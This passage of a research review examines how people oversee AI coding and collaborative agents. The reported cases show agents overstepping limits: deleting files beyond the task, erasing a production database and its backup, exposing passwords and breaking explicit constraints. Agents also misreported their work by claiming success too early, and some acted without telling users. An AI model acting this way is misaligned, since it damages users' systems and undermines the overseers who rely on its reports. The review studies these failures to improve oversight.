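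Auto mode also compares actions with the request. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing, the classifier stopped Claude from taking a role with full administrative control. But the classifier is mainly meant to prevent damage, so it is unlikely to block an agent from adding the new address form to the wrong page. A developer approving each edit by hand might notice the mistake, because permission requests also show people what the agent is doing.

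### A correction after the third file

The agent is editing the third of the five files when the developer remembers that the warehouse's software still reads the old address column. The developer types, "Keep the old column." The message's effect depends on when the agent receives it.

| When the message takes effect | The half-finished work | The old column | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the next safe point | The agent finishes the third file and reads the message before starting the fourth | Stays, if the agent complies | A long command can delay the message |
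| When the work ends | The agent changes all five files and completes the plan | Already gone when the agent reads the message | The correction has become a repair job |
| Immediately, by aborting | The agent stops, perhaps with two files changed and the third incomplete | Stays, unless the deletion has begun | The code may not run until someone finishes or reverses the edits |

A safe point is a moment when no edit or command is in progress. A file edit usually takes an instant, so the wait for a safe point is short, but a shell command can run for much longer. Suppose a single script copies 200,000 addresses and then deletes the old column. The next safe point comes after the deletion, so a developer who wants to prevent it has to abort the script.

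If the script is aborted after copying 80,000 addresses, running it again could copy them twice. A database can avoid this by treating the whole script as a transaction, which either completes or leaves the data as it was. Without a transaction, the agent has to check which addresses are already in the new table before it continues. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a research coding agent whose users can cancel a running shell command, but cancelling does not reverse what the command has already done.

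A message such as "Update the documentation afterwards" can wait until the work ends, since delivering it earlier might distract the agent from an unfinished edit. The three messages can look identical in the chat box, so a tool should show when it will deliver each one and let the user choose. For the old column, the developer could abort first and explain afterwards.

An agent can receive a correction and still not follow it, as happened with the web agents in InterruptBench. On a long task, the correction can also be lost later. When a task outgrows the amount of text the model can handle at once, Sen's agent starts a new session from a summary of the old one. The instructions for the summary require a chronological list of what the agent did, with reasons and relevant code, but don't specifically require the user's corrections. If the summary mentions "created the address table" but not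 the warehouse, the agent could delete the column in the next session after all.

### What a checkpoint brings back

If the developer dislikes the agent's whole approach, restoring a checkpoint from before the first edit can avoid having to reverse each change separately. The checkpoint may cover the project's files, the conversation or both, and each option creates a different problem.

| What returns to its earlier state | What the agent has to work with | What can go wrong |
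|---|---|---|
| Files only | Old files, and a conversation describing edits that no longer exist | The agent builds on the missing edits |
| Conversation only | New files, and no history of how they changed | The agent mistakes its own edits for the developer's |
| Both | Old files and a matching conversation | "Keep the old column" has disappeared with the rest, so the developer has to say it again |

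Restoring both the files and the conversation is usually the easiest to understand, provided the developer repeats any correction that still applies. Restoring only the files keeps the corrections, but the agent should reread the files before doing anything else.

A checkpoint may not cover every file. If a tool saves a copy only when the agent uses its built-in editor, it will have no copy of a file that a shell command deletes. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the opposite problem when they recorded what agents did. A log of shell commands missed changes made with the built-in editor, so they recorded both commands and edits, and also compared the files before and after each run. A checkpoint that saved the whole project folder would be similarly thorough but would use more storage.

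Restoring the folder doesn't undo the agent's changes outside it. If the agent has already deleted the old address column from the database, restoring the files breaks a working shop because the old code still reads that column. The developer also has to restore the column from a backup or write a script that rebuilds it from the new table.

Pushed commits and any emails the agent has sent also remain. A pushed commit is a saved set of changes now in the shared repository. Colleagues may have downloaded it, so the usual remedy is another commit that reverses it.

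Some systems limit these problems in advance. Sen's agent does each task on its own branch in a separate working copy of the project, so the developer can discard the branch without touching their own unfinished edits. Two branches can still use the same database, so the setup would also need a test copy of the database. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier checks for unsaved changes, which may include the developer's own work, before it allows a command that would discard them.

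Backups also need to be beyond the agent's reach. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the production database and its backup, which was on the same storage volume.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how oversight changes with experience, using Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

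Interruptions also increased with experience. New users, with about ten sessions, interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

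That explanation is plausible, but the figures do not prove that experienced users supervise better. Someone who signed up after mid-September 2025 and reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start, and they probably gave Claude harder tasks. A higher interruption rate also does not show that people interrupted at the right moments, because the study did not count the mistakes they missed.

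According to Claude's own classification of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users wanted to take the next step themselves in 7 percent and changed the requirements in 5 percent. The warehouse correction belongs to the largest group, because the developer had information that the agent lacked.

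Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture, reporting that agents rarely stop to ask for clarification. Its dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, about 69 percent of them from Claude Code. The two findings are compatible if questions and interruptions are both uncommon, but the studies also cover different users.

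In SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. About ten times as often, in another 45.7 percent of turns, they pushed back after it had stopped by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Waiting until the agent stops does little harm when a turn is short, and the median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns lasted over 45 minutes, enough time for an agent to finish all five files and delete the column before anyone looked.

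Baumann and colleagues also traced who wrote each line of code. Developers committed 59.4 percent of the lines agents produced, not counting sessions in which people wrote all the committed code. They deleted about 30 percent, and agents rewrote another 8 percent, which leaves roughly 3 percent that people rewrote by hand. Developers thus deleted the agent's lines much more often than they rewrote them. In 34 percent of all sessions, though, the committed code came from both human and agent.

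Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells the product, but its tester study supports not requiring approval for every action, at least for long series of routine requests. Making sure that people are in a position to monitor and intervene is harder. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so new users now start by giving the agent nearly as much freedom as experienced users chose to give it after hundreds of sessions. These new users may not yet know when a running agent needs their attention.

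### What developers correct

Most pushback in real sessions concerns what the agent was told to do, and less concerns faulty code. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions in code editors and command-line tools, some of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. A language model searched the logs for moments when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass discarded poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

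In 38 percent of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. For example, a developer asked for a small database change to let one column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. In 27 percent, the agent had misread the request, and in 23 percent it had misreported its own work, often by claiming success too early. Faulty code was involved in 18 percent. An episode could belong to more than one group.

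False reports make corrections harder to check, as the web agents' empty acknowledgements did. Tang and colleagues found that misalignment became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. Better code alone will not stop agents from breaking constraints or making false reports.

Only 1,504 episodes in the study had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49 percent of them, the developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 percent. Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, cites the 91.49 and 2.99 percent figures to argue that coding agents often ignore their users. These figures do not show how often agents correct themselves, because an episode entered the data only if the developer had objected. The study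 usually left out mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained.

The logs also do not show how often corrections work. The outcome was unknown in 90.67 percent of the episodes, partly because people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. Takeovers are probably undercounted, because they appear in the logs only when the developer mentions them in the chat.

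Developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked, doing so in 13.33 percent of the resolved episodes of this kind. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to reverse. A clear list of recent changes, with a button to reverse each one, could therefore be more useful than another chat message.

In about 90 percent of all episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, and another 8 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and five of those affected something outside the project. In one case, an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted uncommitted work. These proportions are approximate, because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64 percent of the cases the experts checked. The developers had also been watching closely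 enough to object, so people who leave an agent alone for longer may stop less of the damage in time.

### Doing more than the task requires

Some agents do more than the user asked, even when the task is easy. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of the production system's passwords. Three of the four coding agents in the example destroyed the backup, and Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

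An ordinary test would count such a run as a success because the rubbish is gone. Qu and colleagues therefore wrote 500 scenarios with "traps", specific actions the user has not authorised, and ran them about 7,500 times in total. They switched off permission requests so that each agent had to infer the limits of the task.

They also tested whether stating those limits makes a difference. They wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 hand-picked scenarios, identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent". Without the block, out-of-scope runs rose from zero to 13 (17.1 percent) when Claude Code ran GLM-4.6, and from three to 12 with Sonnet 4.6.

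The rise from 0 to 17.1 percent describes one model in a small set of scenarios. In the larger set, which also varied the wording, the files and the possible traps, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. Another model's result without the consent block also varied, from 21.1 percent in one version of the scenarios to 6.6 percent in another. Stating limits seems worthwhile because it takes the user one sentence, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

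The choice of product made a larger difference. The table gives the percentage of runs in the main set with at least one out-of-scope action.

| Coding agent | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 |

OpenHands, an open-source agent, tends to ask before it continues. It completed 75 percent of the tasks, compared with 70 percent for Claude Code, so its caution did not obviously make it less successful. But its figures exclude runs that timed out. The automatic scoring also raised some false alarms, all in one type of scenario that was common among the other three agents, so those agents' rates are probably somewhat too high.

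Asking may also work better in this test than in practice. When OpenHands stopped to ask, presumably nobody was there to answer, so the risky action did not happen. A developer who approves 97 percent of requests might have approved it.

*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs, found out-of-scope actions in 19.51 percent of harmless tasks. It deliberately searched for scenarios that provoke such actions, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often they happen in ordinary work. In one task, the user asked only to move an old database to a new structure, and all four agents exposed the production passwords. The address change carries a similar risk. Its developer could name the files and tables the agent may change, and use deny rules for anything it must never touch.

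### A second agent that steers the first

If people cannot watch a long run, another model could watch it for them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a steering agent that looks for goal drift, in which a working agent pursues a smaller goal at the expense of the overall one. For instance, a search agent might keep looking up a film after it has found the actress it needed. After each step, the steering agent quickly decides whether to intervene. It reasons at length and writes an instruction only if it decides to do so.

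To train it, the researchers returned to points in earlier runs, tried several interventions at each one, and compared the results with what happened when nobody intervened. For a point *s*, let *b* be the average score without an intervention and *R̄*<sub>j</sub> the average score after intervention *j*. With *G* interventions, the priority of that point is

*q*(*s*) = (1/*G*) Σ<sub>j</sub> |*R̄*<sub>j</sub> − *b*|.

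If the agent scores 0.4 alone, and two interventions lead to scores of 0.7 and 0.2, the priority is (0.3 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.25. Because the formula counts harmful changes as well as helpful ones, the quick judgement learns where an intervention would change the score, and the slower part has to learn which intervention would raise it.

On seven sets of search questions, the trained steering agent raised the average score from 42.70 to 49.36 out of 100, intervening an average of 0.93 times per task. It did better than equally trained models that planned the task beforehand or checked the answer afterwards. These results support intervening during the run, but the working agent was a small model from 2024, and each question had a known answer. Shen and colleagues did not test coding, where a developer may not know exactly what they want until they see it.

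Poor steering can do harm. In a team of five agents, an untrained steering agent that intervened at every handoff lowered the average score by 7.14 points and more than doubled the number of turns. The trained version raised the score by 5.34 points.

The proposal gives the human no role during the run. In the address example, a steering agent might detect that the coding agent has redesigned the form five times and tell it to move on. The developer would then see a finished form without learning that the coding agent had got stuck, or that a second model had judged the form good enough. They would also not see when the steering agent detected something odd but did not intervene.

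The steering agent would also need to receive every correction the developer makes, because it compares the work with the goal it was given. If that goal is still the original request, the coding agent's decision to keep the old column could look like drift, and the steering agent might tell it to delete the column after all. The steering agent's own instructions should appear in the same record as the developer's, each labeled with who gave it, so that the developer can overrule them.

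## Experiments on who should take the next step

In most of the earlier cases, the human decides when to take over. An agent can also hand a step to the human, but it has to judge whether the human would do it better and whether the difference is worth the interruption. In a maze experiment, capable models usually gave the first move to the human when the human was closer to the exit, and always recommended a direction. In Collaborative Gym, where people and agents do office tasks together, people mostly preferred the joint results to those of an agent working alone, although the agents often acted without telling them.

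### A maze in which the human is worth two turns

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed two avatars in a small maze, one controlled by an AI model and the other by a human. The team tries to get either avatar to the exit in as few turns as possible. Only one avatar can move per turn, and the model decides which. It can move its own avatar or give the human the turn, with or without recommending a direction. The human can ignore the recommendation.

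The maze has only one route between any two cells, so the researchers can calculate the human's marginal value, meaning how much the team gains by using the human. Suppose the human's avatar starts five moves from the exit and the model's starts seven moves away. The team needs five turns using only the human's avatar and seven using only the model's, so using the human saves two turns. If the avatars swap places, using the human adds two turns. If both start in the same cell, they need the same number of turns, so the human's marginal value is zero.

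With *d*<sub>A</sub> as the agent's distance from the exit and *d*<sub>H</sub> as the human's, the human's advantage is

Δ = *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>H</sub>.

Li and colleagues set Δ to −2, 0 or +2 by moving the starting positions and kept everything else the same. The model received a list of the open passages and both positions, but had to infer who was closer.

A model might also involve the human because it cannot solve the maze. To check this, the researchers first had each model try to solve 50 mazes alone. The table shows these results, followed by how often each model gave the human the first move when they played together.

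| Model | Mazes solved alone | Agent closer | Equal distance | Human closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models involved the human mainly when it helped. Qwen wrongly started with its own avatar in seven of the 40 games where the human was closer. It finished those 40 games in an average of 5.18 turns, the average expected if it lost one turn in each of the seven, so it apparently corrected the mistake immediately.

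Command R gave the human the first move more often when both were equally close than when the human was closer. Across all three conditions, it involved the human in 42.5 percent of its first decisions, compared with 27.5 percent for GPT 5.6 Sol. These averages alone could make Command R, the weaker model, look like the better collaborator.

However, Li and colleagues measured the human's advantage only by distance. Command R chose the right direction about half the time when it worked alone, so a human could have helped even from further away. Some of the handovers that look indiscriminate may therefore have been sensible.

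The link between ability and selective handover also rests on a single weak model, released in 2024. Each figure for joint play comes from 40 games, in which four people, all authors of the paper, each played the same ten mazes. They could not have influenced the first decisions, because the model made those before the human had moved, but ten mazes is still a small sample.

### Asking for a hand and keeping the choice

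In all 480 games, no model gave the human the first move without recommending a direction. Over whole games, handovers without a recommended direction made up on average at most 3 percent of a model's decisions. The models prompted the human to move an avatar but chose where it should go. The human could override that choice, but saw only the area around their own avatar and so had little basis for disagreeing.

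This does not show that models are reluctant to give up decisions. Their instructions said that the human could not see the whole maze, so leaving out a recommendation would have withheld useful information, and adding one had no downside. To find out whether a model will hand over a choice, researchers would need a maze in which the human knows something the model does not, such as which doors are locked.

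Outside the maze, an agent may need a person to act or to make a judgement. An agent that asks someone to solve a CAPTCHA already knows what should happen next, but if it asks which of two hotels they prefer, a strong recommendation could defeat the purpose of asking. Cocoa's users assigned themselves steps partly because they knew things the agent did not, and its recommendations would have been little use in those cases.

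A recommendation also has to be good to help. In the joint games, only 39 to 47 percent of the directions Command R proposed, for itself or the human, led closer to the exit. Its teams finished 45 percent of games when the human started closer to the exit and 17.5 percent when the model did. A weak agent that asks for help but still chooses the direction benefits little from the human's judgement.

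The strong models' success in Li and colleagues' maze may not extend to harder kinds of collaboration. There, one model sees everything and decides who moves, so it needs little from its partner except a good starting position. *The Collaboration Gap* paired 32 models with one another in mazes, and models that did well alone often did worse together.

### Working without turns

Few real tasks have such a clear measure of who should act. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a test environment for three more realistic tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data.

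Neither side has to wait for a turn. The human can send several messages in a row or edit the itinerary while the agent is still searching for flights. The software notifies the agent when shared material changes, a message arrives or nobody has acted for a set time. After each notification, the most successful version of the agent first decides whether to work on the task, send a message or wait. A message can pass a decision to the human, and waiting leaves the next step to them.

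The tasks differ in how much information is private. In the travel task, the human and the agent each have their own search results and table of distances, and both edit one itinerary. If the agent finds that a hotel is full, it has to tell the human or note it in the itinerary, or the human may make plans that depend on that hotel. In the writing task, the searches are private, but the collected papers and the draft are shared. In the data task, everything is shared, including the notebook in which either side can run code.

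Shao and colleagues first tested agents on 312 tasks, with GPT-4o simulating the user. The simulated user had information the agent couldn't see, such as a budget or a list of required headings. The agent had to ask for this information or learn it from feedback.

Collaboration improved the quality of finished work in many of these tests, but teams often finished fewer tasks within the 30-step limit. In the travel task, an agent running on GPT-4o delivered 87.3 percent of plans when working alone, averaging 0.59 out of 1. Its best version working with a simulated user delivered 73.5 percent, averaging 0.67. The gain disappears if missing plans count as zero, since the averages become 0.52 alone and 0.49 together. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average still rises on this measure, from 0.57 to 0.64.

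### What the win rates compare

The researchers then recruited 99 people with relevant expertise or a real need for the work, who completed 50 sessions of each task with GPT-4o. Each person compared the joint result with what an autonomous agent had produced from their opening request. The win rate is the share of sessions in which the person preferred the joint result.

| Task | Win rate of the joint result | Satisfaction with the collaboration, out of 5 | Share of user actions made directly in the task environment |
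|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 3.78 | 24% |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 | 21% |
| Related work | 66% | 3.06 | 32% |

People worked directly as well as sending messages, especially in the writing task. There, many had firm views on how to organise the papers and had to guide the agent step by step, which may explain their lower satisfaction.

The win rates are good evidence that people prefer results they had a chance to shape, but weaker evidence that the agents were good at sharing control, because the autonomous agent worked from only the opening request. A traveller who later mentioned wanting a business-class seat gave the collaborative agent information that the autonomous agent never received. People may also favour a plan they helped to make.

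In a smaller test, 20 professionals on each of two tasks also tried a version in which human and agent had to take turns. On both tasks, 70 percent preferred the version without turns. One said that version let them "step in anytime to guide it". But everyone used the turn-taking version first, so some of the preference may come from practice.

### Silent agents and repeated questions

Three of the researchers read the 150 real sessions and recorded what went wrong. They found communication failures in 65 percent of the sessions and failures of situational awareness in 40 percent. Situational awareness here means the agent's grasp of the current state of the task or collaboration. The table shows the more common types of failure, and a session could have several.

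| Kind | What the agent did | Share of real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Gave no progress updates or did not report that it had finished | 33% |
| Communication | Did not confirm or announce an action beforehand | 29% |
| Communication | Worked without telling the user | 23% |
| Communication | Gave no estimate of how long the work would take | 15% |
| Communication | Summarised its actions poorly | 14% |
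| Communication | Did not ask when the request was unclear | 11% |
| Situational awareness | Took a critical action without confirmation | 18% |
| Situational awareness | Repeated questions, ignoring earlier answers | 13% |
| Situational awareness | Ignored the context of the session | 11% |
| Situational awareness | Did not deal with several messages together | 11% |

Agents asked too little in some sessions and too much in others. In one data session, an agent kept running into the same code errors without asking for help or using the user's suggestions. An agent that repeats a question the user has already answered interrupts them without learning anything new.

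Better software could prevent some of these failures without a better model. Shao and colleagues point out that an interface showing the agent's actions as they happen would reduce silent work. The agent would still have to judge when to ask the user.

### Later results

These first results come from 2024 models. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, reanalysed Collaborative Gym sessions with real users, which ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They added 42 sessions in which people made charts with the newer GPT-5.1.

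They estimated the user's effort in each session by counting the user's tokens in full and the agent's at half, since reading is usually faster than writing. Two travel plans with the same quality rating could differ in effort by a factor of 70, from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens. Sessions with more interaction tended to produce better related-work sections but worse charts, so the right amount of interaction depends on the task.

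In the quarter of sessions with the best quality for the resources they used, agents asked probing questions in 44 percent of their turns, compared with 27 percent in the worst quarter. Both groups had about 1.8 questions per session, so the rate was higher because the better sessions were shorter, and being short is part of what made them count as better. Users' behavior provides stronger evidence, since they repaired misunderstandings almost four times as often in the worst sessions, which were only about twice as long. Imai and colleagues recommend that agents clarify early, but acknowledge that their data cannot show whether doing so causes better sessions.

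Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, used reactions from a simulated user to train two small Qwen models on customer-service tasks. An agent earned credit for a stretch of work if the user then confirmed its proposal or supplied information it had asked for. It lost credit if the user challenged the proposal or had to ask for clarification. When tested on Collaborative Gym with simulated users and no further training, these agents did better than agents trained only on final results on 13 of 16 measures, though they delivered slightly fewer travel plans.

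Newer and stronger models still have trouble recognising when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and checks whether the agent asks for it. Frontier models passed 75 to 89 percent of tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to decide whether to ask. The benchmark penalises unnecessary questions, so an agent cannot do well by asking about everything. Training a smaller model on this measure improved its performance, including on kinds of tasks it had not trained on.

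None of these studies has used real users and a frontier model from 2026 to repeat the comparison between joint and autonomous work. A newer agent might produce a better plan alone, but it might also ask better questions, so the win rates could move in either direction.

### When handing over pays

The maze experiment treats a human's turn and the model's as equally burdensome. In ordinary work, handing over control interrupts someone, so the agent has to weigh that interruption against the risk of making a mistake itself.

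Suppose an agent is filling in a grant application and has to choose a budget category. The agent chooses correctly with probability 0.8, and the human with probability 0.95. A wrong choice takes 60 minutes to fix, and a handover takes five minutes of the human's time. The table compares this agent with one that chooses correctly with probability 0.9.

| | Agent succeeds with probability 0.8 | Agent succeeds with probability 0.9 |
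|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if the agent chooses | 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes | 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes |
| Expected loss if the human chooses | 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes | 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes |
| Saved by handing over | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Cost of handing over | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Net result | 4 minutes gained | 2 minutes lost |

In general, if *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>A</sub> are the human's and the agent's chances of success, *F* is the cost of a failure and *h* is the cost of a handover, handing over pays when

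(*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>) × *F* > *h*.

Here the agent should hand over if its chance of success is below about 0.87. If a mistake took only ten minutes to fix, handing over would save even the weaker agent just 1.5 minutes, so it should make the choice itself. Magentic-UI's instruction to ask the user last is the same however long a mistake would take to fix.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a similar rule with a threshold of 1 − *h*/*F*, which is about 0.92 in this example, so the better agent would hand over after all. Their threshold is higher because they treat the human's answer as correct by definition. That assumption makes sense when the question is what the human wants, but it overstates the benefit of handing over when the human can also be wrong.

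A handover takes more of the user's time at some points in the day than at others. If the user is busy with something else and needs 12 minutes to catch up, the weaker agent should no longer interrupt. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supervises several agents. An agent that solves its own problem leaves the user more attention for the other agents, so whether it should ask depends partly on what those agents need. If the user has five minutes before a meeting and another agent's question would save 20 minutes, that question should come first.

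### Agents that misjudge their own odds

The calculation requires the agent to estimate its chance of success accurately. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.8 but estimates 0.9 would keep the budget choice and lose an average of four minutes each time.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it passed a decision to a human. The models' average estimated success ranged from 76 to 97 percent, while their actual success was between 75 and 80 percent. The models were overconfident in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

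The models also differed in how much risk they would accept. The researchers estimated the success rate at which each model would hand over half of its decisions, which ranged from 53 percent to over 100 percent. A model with a rate above 100 percent would hand over most decisions even if it were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious, so a developer who switches models may get far more or far fewer interruptions with the same instructions.

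Telling a model how bad a mistake is relative to a handover can help it choose between them. When GPT-5-mini was told that a mistake was four times as bad as a handover, and was allowed to reason for longer, it chose correctly between acting and handing over in 87.1 percent of cases, up from 64.7 percent. A small Qwen model trained to calculate the better choice was almost perfect when the prompt included its success rate, but its accuracy fell to about 84 percent when it had to estimate that rate itself.

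An agent's chance of success also changes as it works, for example when a search returns nothing useful. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent keeps updating its estimate of that chance and passes the task to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. In simulations, the method failed when the agent's estimates were badly calibrated. Outside records, such as how often users corrected similar steps, could give an agent a better starting estimate than its own confidence.

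### What the sum leaves out

A person may want to do a step even if the agent would do it better. Cocoa's users kept the work on the central ideas of their research for themselves, and some travellers enjoy choosing their own hotels. The calculation counts the person's time only as something to save, so an agent following it would take over these steps as soon as it became good enough. An agent can avoid this by asking once which steps the person wants to keep.

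The calculation also treats the human's ability as fixed. If a trainee analyst succeeds 70 percent of the time and the agent 90 percent, then by this calculation the agent should never hand over a step. The trainee then gets no practice and may never learn to check the agent's work. Imai and colleagues make a similar point about students, for whom an immediate correct answer may be efficient but defeat the purpose of the exercise. People can also get worse within a single session. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many approval requests.

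Accountability can require a handover even when the calculation favors letting the agent decide. An accountant who signs a company's accounts is answerable for them, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes, so the accountant needs to see the evidence and have a real chance to refuse. An accountant who receives only a recommendation, with no more information than the players in the maze had, may be held responsible for a choice the agent made.
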